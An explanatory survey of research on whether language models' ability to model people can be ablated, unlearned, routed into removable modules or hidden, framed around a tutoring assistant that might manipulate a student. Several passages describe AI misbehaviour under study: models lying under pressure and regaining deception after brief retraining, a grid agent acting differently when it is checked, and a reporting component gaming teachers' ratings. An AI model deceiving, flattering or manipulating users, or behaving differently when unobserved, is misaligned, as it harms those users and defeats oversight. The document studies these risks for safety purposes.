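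Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on tests of both theory of mind and implied meaning. The researchers estimated that a network that had scored 70 percent would fall to about 64 percent on theory of mind and 63 percent on implied meaning. But zeroing the least responsive units would also have lowered its score to about 65 or 66 percent, so most of the drop wasn't specific to the units selected using the stories.

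The results also depended on which stories the researchers used to choose units. Of the eight ways they tried, only those based on false beliefs or economic games picked out units whose removal did more harm than the control. Performance on implied meaning also did not fall clearly more than performance on general language tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore call their evidence for shared machinery "suggestive".

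A further test on 13 of the networks measured entity tracking, in which a network reads what is in each of several boxes and then says what a particular box contains. For most ways of choosing the units, removing them hurt entity tracking more than theory of mind. That makes sense, since working out where Tom will look for his keys requires keeping track of where the keys have been. Solving analogies was less affected. An engineer who removed these units to stop the ratings build from modeling Ana might therefore find that it also loses track of which exercises she has done.

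An earlier study shows that a precise cut can be misleading. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched for individual weights that theory of mind depends on. They estimated how much a small change in each weight would hurt performance on false-belief tasks, then selected the most sensitive weights, excluding those also important for predicting ordinary text. They replaced the selected weights with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001 percent of a network's weights, or about 80,000 in a network with 8 billion, was enough to harm performance. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks fell from 67 to 43 percent, while changing random weights had no such effect.

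The same change also made most of the networks worse at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and understanding, and at repeating a passage of text, which suggests that these weights are not a switch for theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these networks encode the position of each word. Jamba, a network that encodes position differently, had no such set of weights, and its theory-of-mind score rose slightly after the same treatment. The individual scores are also evidence against a switch. In one version of Llama 3, accuracy on one kind of false-belief story rose from 87.5 to 96 percent, while accuracy on matching stories where the character had learned the truth fell from 89.5 to 66.5 percent. The damaged network seems to have kept the idea of belief but attributed false beliefs too readily. The effects are probably somewhat inflated as well, because the researchers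 tried many numbers of weights and reported the one that did the most harm to theory of mind.

### How far these findings agree

Han and colleagues describe social reasoning as a fairly distinct module, while Tsvilodub and colleagues find it mixed up with other skills. Some of this apparent conflict comes from what they tested. Han and colleagues' language tasks mostly cover grammar and word meanings, and ablating social neurons did little harm to performance on them. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a clearer effect on understanding irony and hints, which in people seems to rely on the same brain network as theory of mind. Someone who accepts that social reasoning is a fairly distinct module could reasonably include these skills in it and expect them to suffer together.

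The methods also differ. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and replaced their activations with realistic values. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose units that responded differently to two kinds of story, which doesn't show that the network uses them to answer. These units were also part of each layer's combined output, which feeds into every later layer, so zeroing them can disturb almost any ability. This method should therefore cause more side effects than Han and colleagues' method, even if the underlying organization is the same.

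The loss of entity tracking is harder to explain away, as is the link Wu and colleagues found between theory of mind and word position. Both suggest that reasoning about minds depends on general mechanisms for tracking where things are in a story or where words are in a text. Han and colleagues would have missed this dependence because they didn't test entity tracking or examine attention, where the weights Wu and colleagues changed had their main effect. The available evidence suggests that networks have some neurons that specialize in social reasoning, but that the ability also depends on parts an engineer would want to keep.

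### Modules in a mixture-of-experts model

Some networks have visible divisions that might be better places to cut. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If one group of experts did the modeling of people, engineers could block the router from sending tokens to that group.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this idea on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. It has 128 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one that is always on. The researchers identified six families of 16 experts each, which the router favored for math, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. They recorded the families and their criteria for a module before switching anything off. A family counted as a module only if switching it off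 hurt its own subject more than switching off 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt any other subject.

Arabic passed easily. Removing its family of experts made predicting the next token of Arabic text about as uncertain as a choice among 49 equally likely options, up from 8. On the researchers' scale, Arabic lost 1.80, and no other language lost more than 0.43. Spanish lost 1.29, with a worst side effect of 0.43, almost exactly a third as large. Spanish and math both passed under the original rule but failed once the researchers allowed for sampling error, so Arabic was the only robust module of the six.

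The other verdicts also depended on what the researchers measured. The math experts looked separate when the researchers measured the probability the network assigned to correct solutions. But when the network had to solve problems, removing those experts lowered its score by 16 points in math and 11 points in general knowledge, although these tests used only 25 and 80 questions. Switching off 32 of the experts that the network used most widely lowered its score on a general test by only about 11 points, which suggests some redundancy.

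No family in this study involved social reasoning, so it doesn't show whether Command A+ has a module for modeling people. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas math and code share steps of reasoning with other subjects. If that is right, social reasoning is probably more like math. The study also examined a division that emerged during training, so it provides little evidence about networks that designers train to be modular from the start.

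### Whether removed abilities come back

In unlearning, engineers train the network further until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge or behavior. Unlike ablation, this doesn't require finding the relevant parts of the network first. The risk is that the extra training suppresses the knowledge or behavior without removing it.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget a set of facts, then retrained it on 80 percent of them and tested it on the other 20 percent. The retraining didn't supply the tested answers, so if the model recovers them, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

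The network answered 57.6 percent of the questions correctly before unlearning. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 28.7 percent, not far above guessing, but retraining raised it to 54.6 percent. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same pattern for other versions of this network. Two common methods lost 27 and 30 points of their effect after modest retraining. Some versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had already severely damaged their general behavior.

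Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why knowledge returns so easily. A network's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the dominant directions reflect patterns that many inputs share. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the network along these directions. Retraining on related material then pushes back along the same ones. They estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses as

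recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 90 percent of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining would have reversed only about 2 percent.

This suggests making the change along minor directions instead, and the researchers built a method to do so. Combined with two earlier techniques, it lowered the network's score on the cyberattack questions to 25.9 percent, and retraining raised it only to 31.6 percent. The network's general knowledge barely declined. Relearning is therefore not inevitable, at least for a defined set of facts and the kind of retraining the researchers tried.

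Human modeling is a different target. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing socially harmful behavior are separate problems, because networks represent the two differently. It cites earlier work on toxic language, where training made a network more polite by teaching it to bypass the directions that produce toxic text, which stayed largely in place.

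### The closest test of a social ability

Deception is the closest thing to human modeling that researchers have tried to make a model unlearn in this way. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) worked with two 32-billion-parameter language models. They collected questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but falsely under pressure, such as when it was instructed to agree with the user. They wanted to remove the link between pressure and lying while keeping the model's knowledge.

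Two models were trained with a simple method to give their plain answers even under pressure. Deception almost disappeared, but the models also learned to ignore their instructions more generally. Before this training, they kept 27 and 28 of 30 secrets that users had good reason to want kept, such as a planned surprise. Afterward, each kept 2. This damage did not show up on standard tests of math and general knowledge.

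Tang and Khanna then trained the models to note the pressure in their reasoning, decide not to give in to it, and answer truthfully. The training also included practice at following legitimate instructions. Deception fell from 50 to 2.5 percent in one model and from 67 to 1 percent in the other, and the models still kept 25 and 28 secrets.

The improvement was easy to undo. After ten training steps on deceptive answers to questions the models had not seen before, an automatic check flagged 72 and 78 percent of answers as deceptive, compared with 71 and 63 percent before any unlearning. The same kind of training turned only 44 and 31 percent of answers deceptive when the original models had answered honestly. This suggests that the tendency to deceive had survived in the weights and that a little training could restore it. Training on honest answers didn't bring it back, even after 100 steps,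 in the versions the researchers tested. They could also make the removal more resistant to deceptive training, but the more resistant versions followed their instructions even less, and one of the models still became deceptive again after 25 steps.

The successful method also left the human model intact. Both models still mentioned the user in nearly all of their reasoning under pressure, and could presumably still predict what that user wanted to hear. The method changed how they used those predictions. That may be enough for a company that mainly wants its assistant to stop flattering Ana, and it avoids most of the side effects of cutting out theory of mind. But it isn't enough for someone who shares Garrabrant's view that overseers can't tell helpful thinking about people from manipulative thinking, because the models still reason about people.

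There seems to be no published experiment that uses unlearning to remove theory of mind or persuasive skill and then checks whether further training restores it. Such an experiment would have to show that the network can no longer predict what people will do in unfamiliar situations but can still understand a hint and follow a story, and that both remain true after retraining.

Even without an attacker, a company that removed the human model from the build trained on star ratings would probably keep collecting ratings and training on them. This would again reward the network for distinguishing panicking students from calm ones.

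## Whether human modeling can be kept in one component by design

The company could train the network so that human modeling develops in one place from the start, instead of cutting it out of a finished network. The case for preferring explicit models depends on something like this being possible, and on the component's answers revealing no more about Ana than their labels describe.

Salomone and colleagues found only one robust example of this kind of separation arising unplanned. Researchers have tried two ways of training it into a network instead. One assigns roles to parts of the network, and the other controls which parts can learn from which data.

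### Experts with assigned roles

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided language models into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, based on networks in the human brain. They started from trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer. At each layer, a router sends each token to one of the copies.

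The experts got their roles from only 3,055 worked examples, about a thousand of them social, covering irony, deceit, emotions and false beliefs. Another language model labeled each sentence of the worked answers with one of the four roles, and each expert trained on the tokens labeled for it. The researchers then trained the router alone on the same examples, and finally the whole network on 939,000 ordinary instructions and answers without role labels. The experts mostly kept their roles, and the router's preference for the social expert correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states.

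Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on math problems, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the project page for the revised version, reports the same pattern. This suggests that engineers could remove the social expert without harming math. But the researchers tested these ablations only on math and broad measures of knowledge and reasoning, not on theory of mind, so we don't know how much social reasoning disappeared with the expert. In sample replies, a network without it was coherent but lacked empathy, which doesn't show that it lost the ability to predict what people will do.

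The other experts probably kept a good deal of social knowledge. All four started as copies of the same layers, so the logic expert began with whatever knowledge of people those layers contained, and nothing in the training penalized it for keeping that knowledge. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* that ordinary language models already have such knowledge. When they told models to focus on one of six domains, including social content, the instruction alone tended to make the models' activations better at predicting activity in the matching brain regions.

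AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched their networks for units that respond to theory of mind. The search picked out the social expert only weakly, though more clearly in the larger network. It used ten pairs of stories, so it may have missed many relevant units.

Dividing the network lowered its test scores only modestly. The largest divided network scored about 3 points lower on MMLU than an undivided network trained on the same data, and less than 1 point lower on one of the math tests. The division required separate copies of the attention mechanism, because the larger networks failed to specialize when the experts shared attention.

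### Controlling what each example teaches

Gradient routing controls separation through the training data. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, which shows how to adjust the weight to predict that example better. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the rule is

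new weight = old weight − η × mask × gradient,

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose a conversation with a panicking student produces a gradient of 0.4 for a weight in the planner and 0.1 for a weight in the user-state component. Both weights start at 1, and η is 0.1. Ordinary training changes them to 0.96 and 0.99. If the mask is 0 for the planner and 1 for the component, the planner's weight stays at 1 and only the component learns from the conversation. Engineers can later set the component's weights to zero to remove what it learned.

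Cloud and colleagues found that designers may not need to label every example that teaches a network something about people, which would be impossible. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the network's activations. After training, the network also associated that number with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once part of the network has learned something useful, it also helps predict related examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

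Their largest test used a network with 0.7 billion parameters and tried to isolate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 1.69 on biology texts and 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so at first the deletion did more general damage than targeted damage. The researchers repaired the network with a little training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology by retraining it on two documents. Its loss on biology texts was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher.

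Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter in *Beyond Data Filtering* by preventing labeled examples from changing any weight outside the removable part. They also switched that part off while training on some of the other data, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a network with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The effect on other subjects was equivalent to losing about 5 percent of the training on them. Restoring the knowledge of biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. It also took 350 steps for a network trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

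They also measured leakage directly, in a network trained on English and Spanish and meant to keep Spanish in the removable part. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the removable part, the network's remaining Spanish matched that of an ordinary network trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text had, in effect, leaked. The share was smaller in larger networks, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

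*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Each layer has a shared core and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer adds the core's output to that of whichever modules are switched on, so a company could use one network to give different customers different abilities. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, networks with some modules switched off closely matched networks trained without those subjects, and the separation became clearer as the networks grew.

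Roland and colleagues measure a network's skill at a subject as the share of ordinary training needed to reach it. When only half the data was labeled, a network trained without the labeled examples still had a skill of 0.85 on the excluded subjects, compared with 0.60 for a network with its modules switched off. In an experiment on children's stories, the core scored 0.94 on its own topics, slightly below the 0.96 of networks trained on filtered data. In another experiment, where the modules' topics made up a fifth of the data, the core scored about 0.88.

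### Why people are harder to isolate than viruses

None of these three studies tried to isolate human modeling, which would probably be harder to isolate than any subject they did try. A skill of 0.60 is a large reduction but far from zero. In the experiment on children's stories, even a network that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, presumably because most of what it needed to predict them also appears in other stories. This would be even more true of people. Each of Roland and colleagues' subjects made up about a quarter of a percent of the training text, whereas people appear in a large share of all text and wrote nearly all of it. A network can learn about authors even from articles that never mention them, as Andreas's encyclopedia showed.

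Designers would also have to decide which examples to route. An article on influenza clearly belongs with virology, but a chemistry lesson in which the teacher anticipates a common misunderstanding is harder to place. If it goes to the human-modeling component, the planner misses some chemistry, and if it goes to the planner, the planner learns something about students. Shilov and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem, since removing biology also somewhat weakened their network in medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

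Some leakage is also deliberate. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues let examples from the four subjects update the shared core half the time, which makes the network better at those subjects but weakens the separation. A company that wanted good advice for Ana would be tempted to do the same. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive later training, such as training on user ratings. In the ratings build, the network learns to tell panic from calm during that later training.

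Even a clean removal wouldn't stop the network from using what it reads. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could restore a removed ability by supplying the missing information in the prompt. For the planner, that information could be a handbook on persuasion, or just a long record of how Ana responded to earlier messages.

Separating behaviors may be more practical than separating knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid containing two kinds of goal, diamonds and ghosts, and wanted it to seek only diamonds. They could check which kind it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see which goals were subject to checking. Under ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts when they were subject to checking and to seek them when they weren't. With gradient routing, they used the checked episodes to train a separate module for each kind of goal,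 then switched off the ghost module. With 5 percent of goals checked, this agent did about as well as an ordinarily trained agent with six times as many goals checked.

A company could try something similar with flattery, by routing the examples that its staff recognize as flattering to a module it later deletes. However, the grid had only two clearly distinct goals, and flattery may be harder to separate from good encouragement. Cloud and colleagues also point out that the method requires the agent to behave coherently after the module is deleted.

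### Named scores that carry unnamed information

Even if the company succeeds and all the planner's information about Ana comes from the user-state component, that component could still pass on information its labels don't describe. Research on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, shows how this can happen. These networks first convert an input into scores for named concepts, then base their answer on those scores alone. One might identify a bird from scores for features such as wing color. People can read and correct the scores, much as a teacher can correct Ana's record.

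A score between 0 and 1 can encode more than one fact. Suppose the component reports how likely it is that a student is stressed, and half of all stressed students prefer praise to correction. It gives the ones who prefer praise a score of 0.98 and the others 0.96. An auditor would conclude from either score that the student is stressed. But the planner can learn that any stressed student who scores above 0.97 prefers praise, a preference that isn't listed in the record.

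If the designers train the component and the planner together, training may favor this code. A common penalty for a score s, when the student really is stressed, is

penalty = −ln(s),

which is 0.020 for a score of 0.98 and 0.041 for 0.96. Using the lower score for half of the students therefore adds only about 0.01 to the average penalty. In return, the planner learns who prefers praise. If the system also has to predict that preference, its average penalty there falls from 0.69, the cost of a 50–50 guess, to zero.

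A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit of information, but a score with two decimal places has about 100 possible values and can carry up to 6.6 bits. Ten such scores can carry up to 66 bits, and the ten yes-or-no labels take up at most 10 of those bits.

Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that scores in these models encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies only partly work. Training the component first and then freezing it prevents the two parts from learning a shared code, but the scores may still carry extra information. If the component tends to give 0.7 instead of 0.95 to stressed students who write very short messages, the planner can use that difference to learn how such students behave.

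Rounding the scores removes the code in the example, because 0.98 and 0.96 both become 1. It also removes legitimate information, such as the difference between mild and severe stress, so the planner's advice may get worse. The designers could make up for this by adding more named concepts, including one for preferring praise. An auditor could then at least see that preference.

### A written profile and a learned vector

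Some designers give the unnamed information a place of its own. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, combine a written description of each user with a vector learned from that user's choices between pairs of replies. They include the vector because people rarely describe all their preferences and may not be able to. One version calculates it as

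user vector = shared vector + personal offset,

where the shared vector represents what users have in common and the offset represents how one user differs. A new user gets only the shared vector until the system has trained on their choices. The method scaled to a task with 1,500 real users, and across the researchers' tests it fitted individual preferences better than training that ignored differences between users.

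Li and colleagues call the description explicit and the vector implicit. Engineers know exactly where the vector is, so it is implicit only in that people can't read it, as with a recommender's user vector. Ana's description might include her liking for short explanations, while her vector reflects that she chooses praise over correction. If she asked to see her profile, the company could show her the description and a list of numbers.

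The company could also set her offset to zero, and the system would treat her like a new user. As with a recommender's vector, this would remove only part of what the system has learned. Li and colleagues train the vectors together with the language model, so the model itself may still detect from students' writing which of them want praise.

### Where knowledge of people ends

All these designs assume that designers can say which knowledge belongs in the component. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to doubt this in 1983. He thought that a module of the mind works with only a limited range of information. An optical illusion, for instance, still fools viewers who know the truth, because the visual system can't use that knowledge. Reasoning about other people seems to lack any such limit, because anything people think about can matter when predicting them. To predict what Ana will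 do tonight, it may help to know how exams work, what fractions are, whether the library is open, and how long the bus takes.

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) compare a person's theory of mind to a small programming language designed for a single purpose. Their example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists use, with special terms such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". They liken thinking about a particular situation to writing a program in that language.

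A program about someone playing tic-tac-toe has to include the rules of the game, which come from outside memo. Memo itself supplies only the general connections between what people believe, want and choose. Similarly, a program about Ana might state that she wants to pass her exam, thinks it covers only chapter 4, and will choose what to study. The exam date and the contents of the chapter would come from elsewhere. The component for reasoning about minds therefore has a clear boundary, even though its programs can use any fact about the world.

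This answers Fodor's problem well for human thought, which is what Chandra and colleagues set out to explain, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to contain human modeling. The component is small and abstract, and much of what a manipulator needs, such as the fact that Ana panics before exams, could count as knowledge outside it. Deleting the component might not permanently remove the ability to model people either, because a planner with strong general reasoning might rebuild its theory of mind. Similarly, programmers often build special-purpose languages as libraries within general-purpose ones, and without the library they can still write the same programs at greater length.

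The proposal does suggest a different way to restrict a component, by limiting what its language can express. Chandra and colleagues describe a simpler version of memo for the theory of mind of a three-year-old who can't yet represent false beliefs. If a planner had to reason about Ana in such a language, it couldn't work out how to benefit from giving her a false belief. But it also couldn't represent her mistaken belief that the exam covers only chapter 4, which a tutor would need to correct.

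### Hiding people from part of the system

Christiano, who doubted that removing a few neurons would remove information from BERT, made the less demanding proposal in 2021 that designers hide information about people from only part of a system. He was concerned that a system trained on people's judgments of its answers might learn to predict what the judges would say instead of reporting the information it has. If the part that answers can't easily predict people, honest answers may be easier for it to learn.

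For example, suppose the company wants a reporting component that tells teachers whether a student has understood a chapter. Teachers rate each report, and they tend to believe that calm students have understood. A component that models this tendency can get good ratings by reporting that every calm student understood. If the component has only the students' answers to exercises, it can't use this shortcut and is more likely to report what the answers show.

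The ratings are a weak point because they come from the people whose habits the designers want to hide. If 10 percent of students are calm but confused, 1,000 rated reports will include about 100 cases in which teachers reward the wrong answer. If the component can detect calmness, even indirectly from how a student writes, it may learn the shortcut from these cases without any prior knowledge of teachers. Exercises and questions also carry information about the people who wrote them.

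Designers would also need to check that the information is hidden. Elazar and Goldberg's networks passed such a check during training, but a new classifier could still infer the race of a tweet's author from them. Partial hiding may produce a component that answers most questions honestly but repeats the judges' errors where it has learned them. Judges are least likely to notice a wrong answer when it matches their own error.

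The proposal also fits some tasks much better than others. A component that reports on bridges or chemical reactions can do without most information about people, but one that reports on Ana's understanding needs information about her beliefs. The designers would have to give it information about students while withholding information about teachers, but information about how students make mistakes is also information about how teachers make them.

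## Whether implicit models are weaker and less usable for manipulation

The case against implicit models depends on two assumptions, that they predict people about as well as explicit models and that they are about as easy to use for manipulation. If either is wrong, the company might have a reason to prefer the ratings build even though nobody can fully inspect it. Accuracy is easier to compare than ease of manipulation, because psychologists have long built explicit models of how people choose and collected data to test them.

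### A language model trained on ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, on plain-text versions of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In some experiments people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and in others they learn which tarot cards predict rain. The training left Llama's original weights unchanged and adjusted only added weights, equal to 0.15 percent of the total.

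The researchers compared Centaur with Llama as it was before this training, and with cognitive models, which are short sets of equations that psychologists write for one kind of task. A typical cognitive model for the slot machines stores a value for each machine and updates it after every payout:

new value = old value + α × (payout − old value),

where α sets how fast the person learns. If a machine has a value of 0.5, α is 0.5 and the machine pays 1, its new value is 0.75. The model then predicts that the person will tend to choose the machine with the higher value. Anyone can read these numbers and see what they mean.

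Each model's score is the average of

−ln(probability given to the choice the person actually made),

so lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
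| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

On the familiar experiments, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models and 56 percent for Llama. It beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

Centaur is an explicit human model, since Binz and colleagues built it to predict choices, but its contents are as hard to read as any chatbot's. Llama is the implicit model, because it acquired its knowledge of people from ordinary text. On the familiar experiments, Llama came within 0.02 of the psychologists' models. On the task with three slot machines, it clearly beat the cognitive model, which generalized badly from simpler tasks. So an implicit model can be about as accurate as a hand-written explicit one, and a little training on the right data can turn it into an explicit model that is better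 than both.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such a model to some of one person's choices and test it on the rest, but here it had to predict other people's choices. Centaur's special training may also matter less than the table suggests. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), other language models that were given a description of one of the experiments fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

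A readable model can also match an implicit one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, recommended each. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more recommendations and follow the best expert only when there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this rule into a formula and scored it on a measure that penalizes poor predictions and complexity. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had missed, and found that in all of them people had followed a more reliable expert over the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting recommendations and following the best expert, which lowered the score to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

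### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating the person. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right most of the time, because even people who adapt to the swap repeat most of their choices. But if the program plays the game itself, it keeps choosing the same machine even after the swap.

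Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice in this game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama's own play was closer to the target pattern, although the target in this game came from a cognitive model, not from people. In a second game, which used human data, people explored more when they had more rounds left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but it did not reproduce this pattern when it played. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored like people in the same game, so the two teams disagree. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a cognitive model beat it at both prediction and simulation.

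This matters more for long plans than for short ones. The planner build needs only one prediction per reply to choose between two replies to Ana. But to plan a month of messages meant to keep her subscribed, it has to base each later prediction on the reactions it has already predicted, so errors like Centaur's would accumulate.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. On four tasks, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the option labeled J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the list of choices, it remained better on two. Its predictions were best with the original text, so it uses the context. But Liu and Ding suggest it relies heavily on statistical patterns, such as whether people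 tend to repeat a choice or alternate.

Accuracy of this kind is of little use for manipulation, because a planner has to predict how Ana's behavior would change if it changed the message. A model that mostly predicts she will act as she has before could be right about her nearly every day and still give almost the same prediction for every draft of the message.

Other critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind at all. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that the model behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Much of this criticism concerns whether Centaur explains how people think, but a manipulator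 needs only predictions that stay accurate when the message changes.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

A language model can also have accurate knowledge of a person and fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent.

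| Network | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognized what the character didn't know, but predicted the character's behavior no better than chance. It did far worse than chance on the judgment question, presumably because it judged Mary as if she knew about the mold. The three networks at the bottom of the table reason at length before answering, which helped some more than others. GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, still scored 34 points lower on behavior than on awareness.

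The ratings build could make the same mistake about Ana, who thinks the exam covers only chapter 4. If asked whether she knows that chapter 5 is included, the network might correctly answer no, but then predict that she will spend the evening studying it.

Including a network's own answer in the next question removes much of the problem. When Gu and colleagues did this with the answer about Mary's awareness, GPT-4o's score on behavior rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9 percent. Prompting the networks to reason step by step helped less, raising the scores to 62.8 and 77.2 percent. In one story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o's step-by-step answer discussed the danger and concluded that the neighbor would stay away and alert animal control, but it didn't account for the neighbor not knowing about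 the snake.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same gap in three small open networks. On Gu and colleagues' stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4 percent on awareness and 28.9 percent on behavior. A reminder raised its behavior score to 63.2 percent, and adding a few steps of training on a similar question, with the answer supplied, raised it to 69.7 percent. But the gap depends heavily on the test. On another set of stories, the three networks scored at most 8.5 points lower on applying what they knew about characters than on recognizing it. On a test about mental states that change over time, one scored 7.3 points higher on applying it. Neither study covers the latest chatbots, so the gap may be smaller in the systems people use now.

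These results somewhat support the view that implicit knowledge of people is harder to use, but they also show that making it usable can take little work. A planner could query the network for Ana's beliefs, store the answer and include it in the next query. The stored answer would serve as a very small user-state component, and the planner would get better predictions from knowledge already in the network.

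A correct prediction helps a system only if the system uses it to choose its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly predicts its opponent will play rock in rock-paper-scissors, then plays scissors and loses.

### Persuading a listener whose mind is hidden

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a system acts on what it knows about a listener. In its game, a persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A out of three. The listener starts out preferring C and lacks four of the nine facts about the proposals. Learning a particular two of those four makes A the best choice, but learning all four makes B the best. The persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and wants, disclose the right facts and withhold the rest.

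The game sometimes displayed the listener's knowledge and preferences to the persuader, who otherwise had to ask or guess. The researchers compared OpenAI's o3 model with human persuaders, using three kinds of listener. The first was a program that always made the best choice given its preferences and information, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. The second was people playing the same role with assigned preferences, and the third was people with their own opinions. The table gives the share of games in which the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

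| Listener | o3, mind hidden | o3, mind shown | People, mind hidden | People, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the listener was a program, o3 did no better than chance if it had to ask what the listener knew or wanted, and about three times as well as people if it didn't. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and disclosed twice as many facts, an approach that worked much better on human listeners. In the role-play version, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game about what the listener knew or wanted, but it won half the games. People can volunteer such information without being asked, and listeners with their own opinions can also change their minds about what matters.

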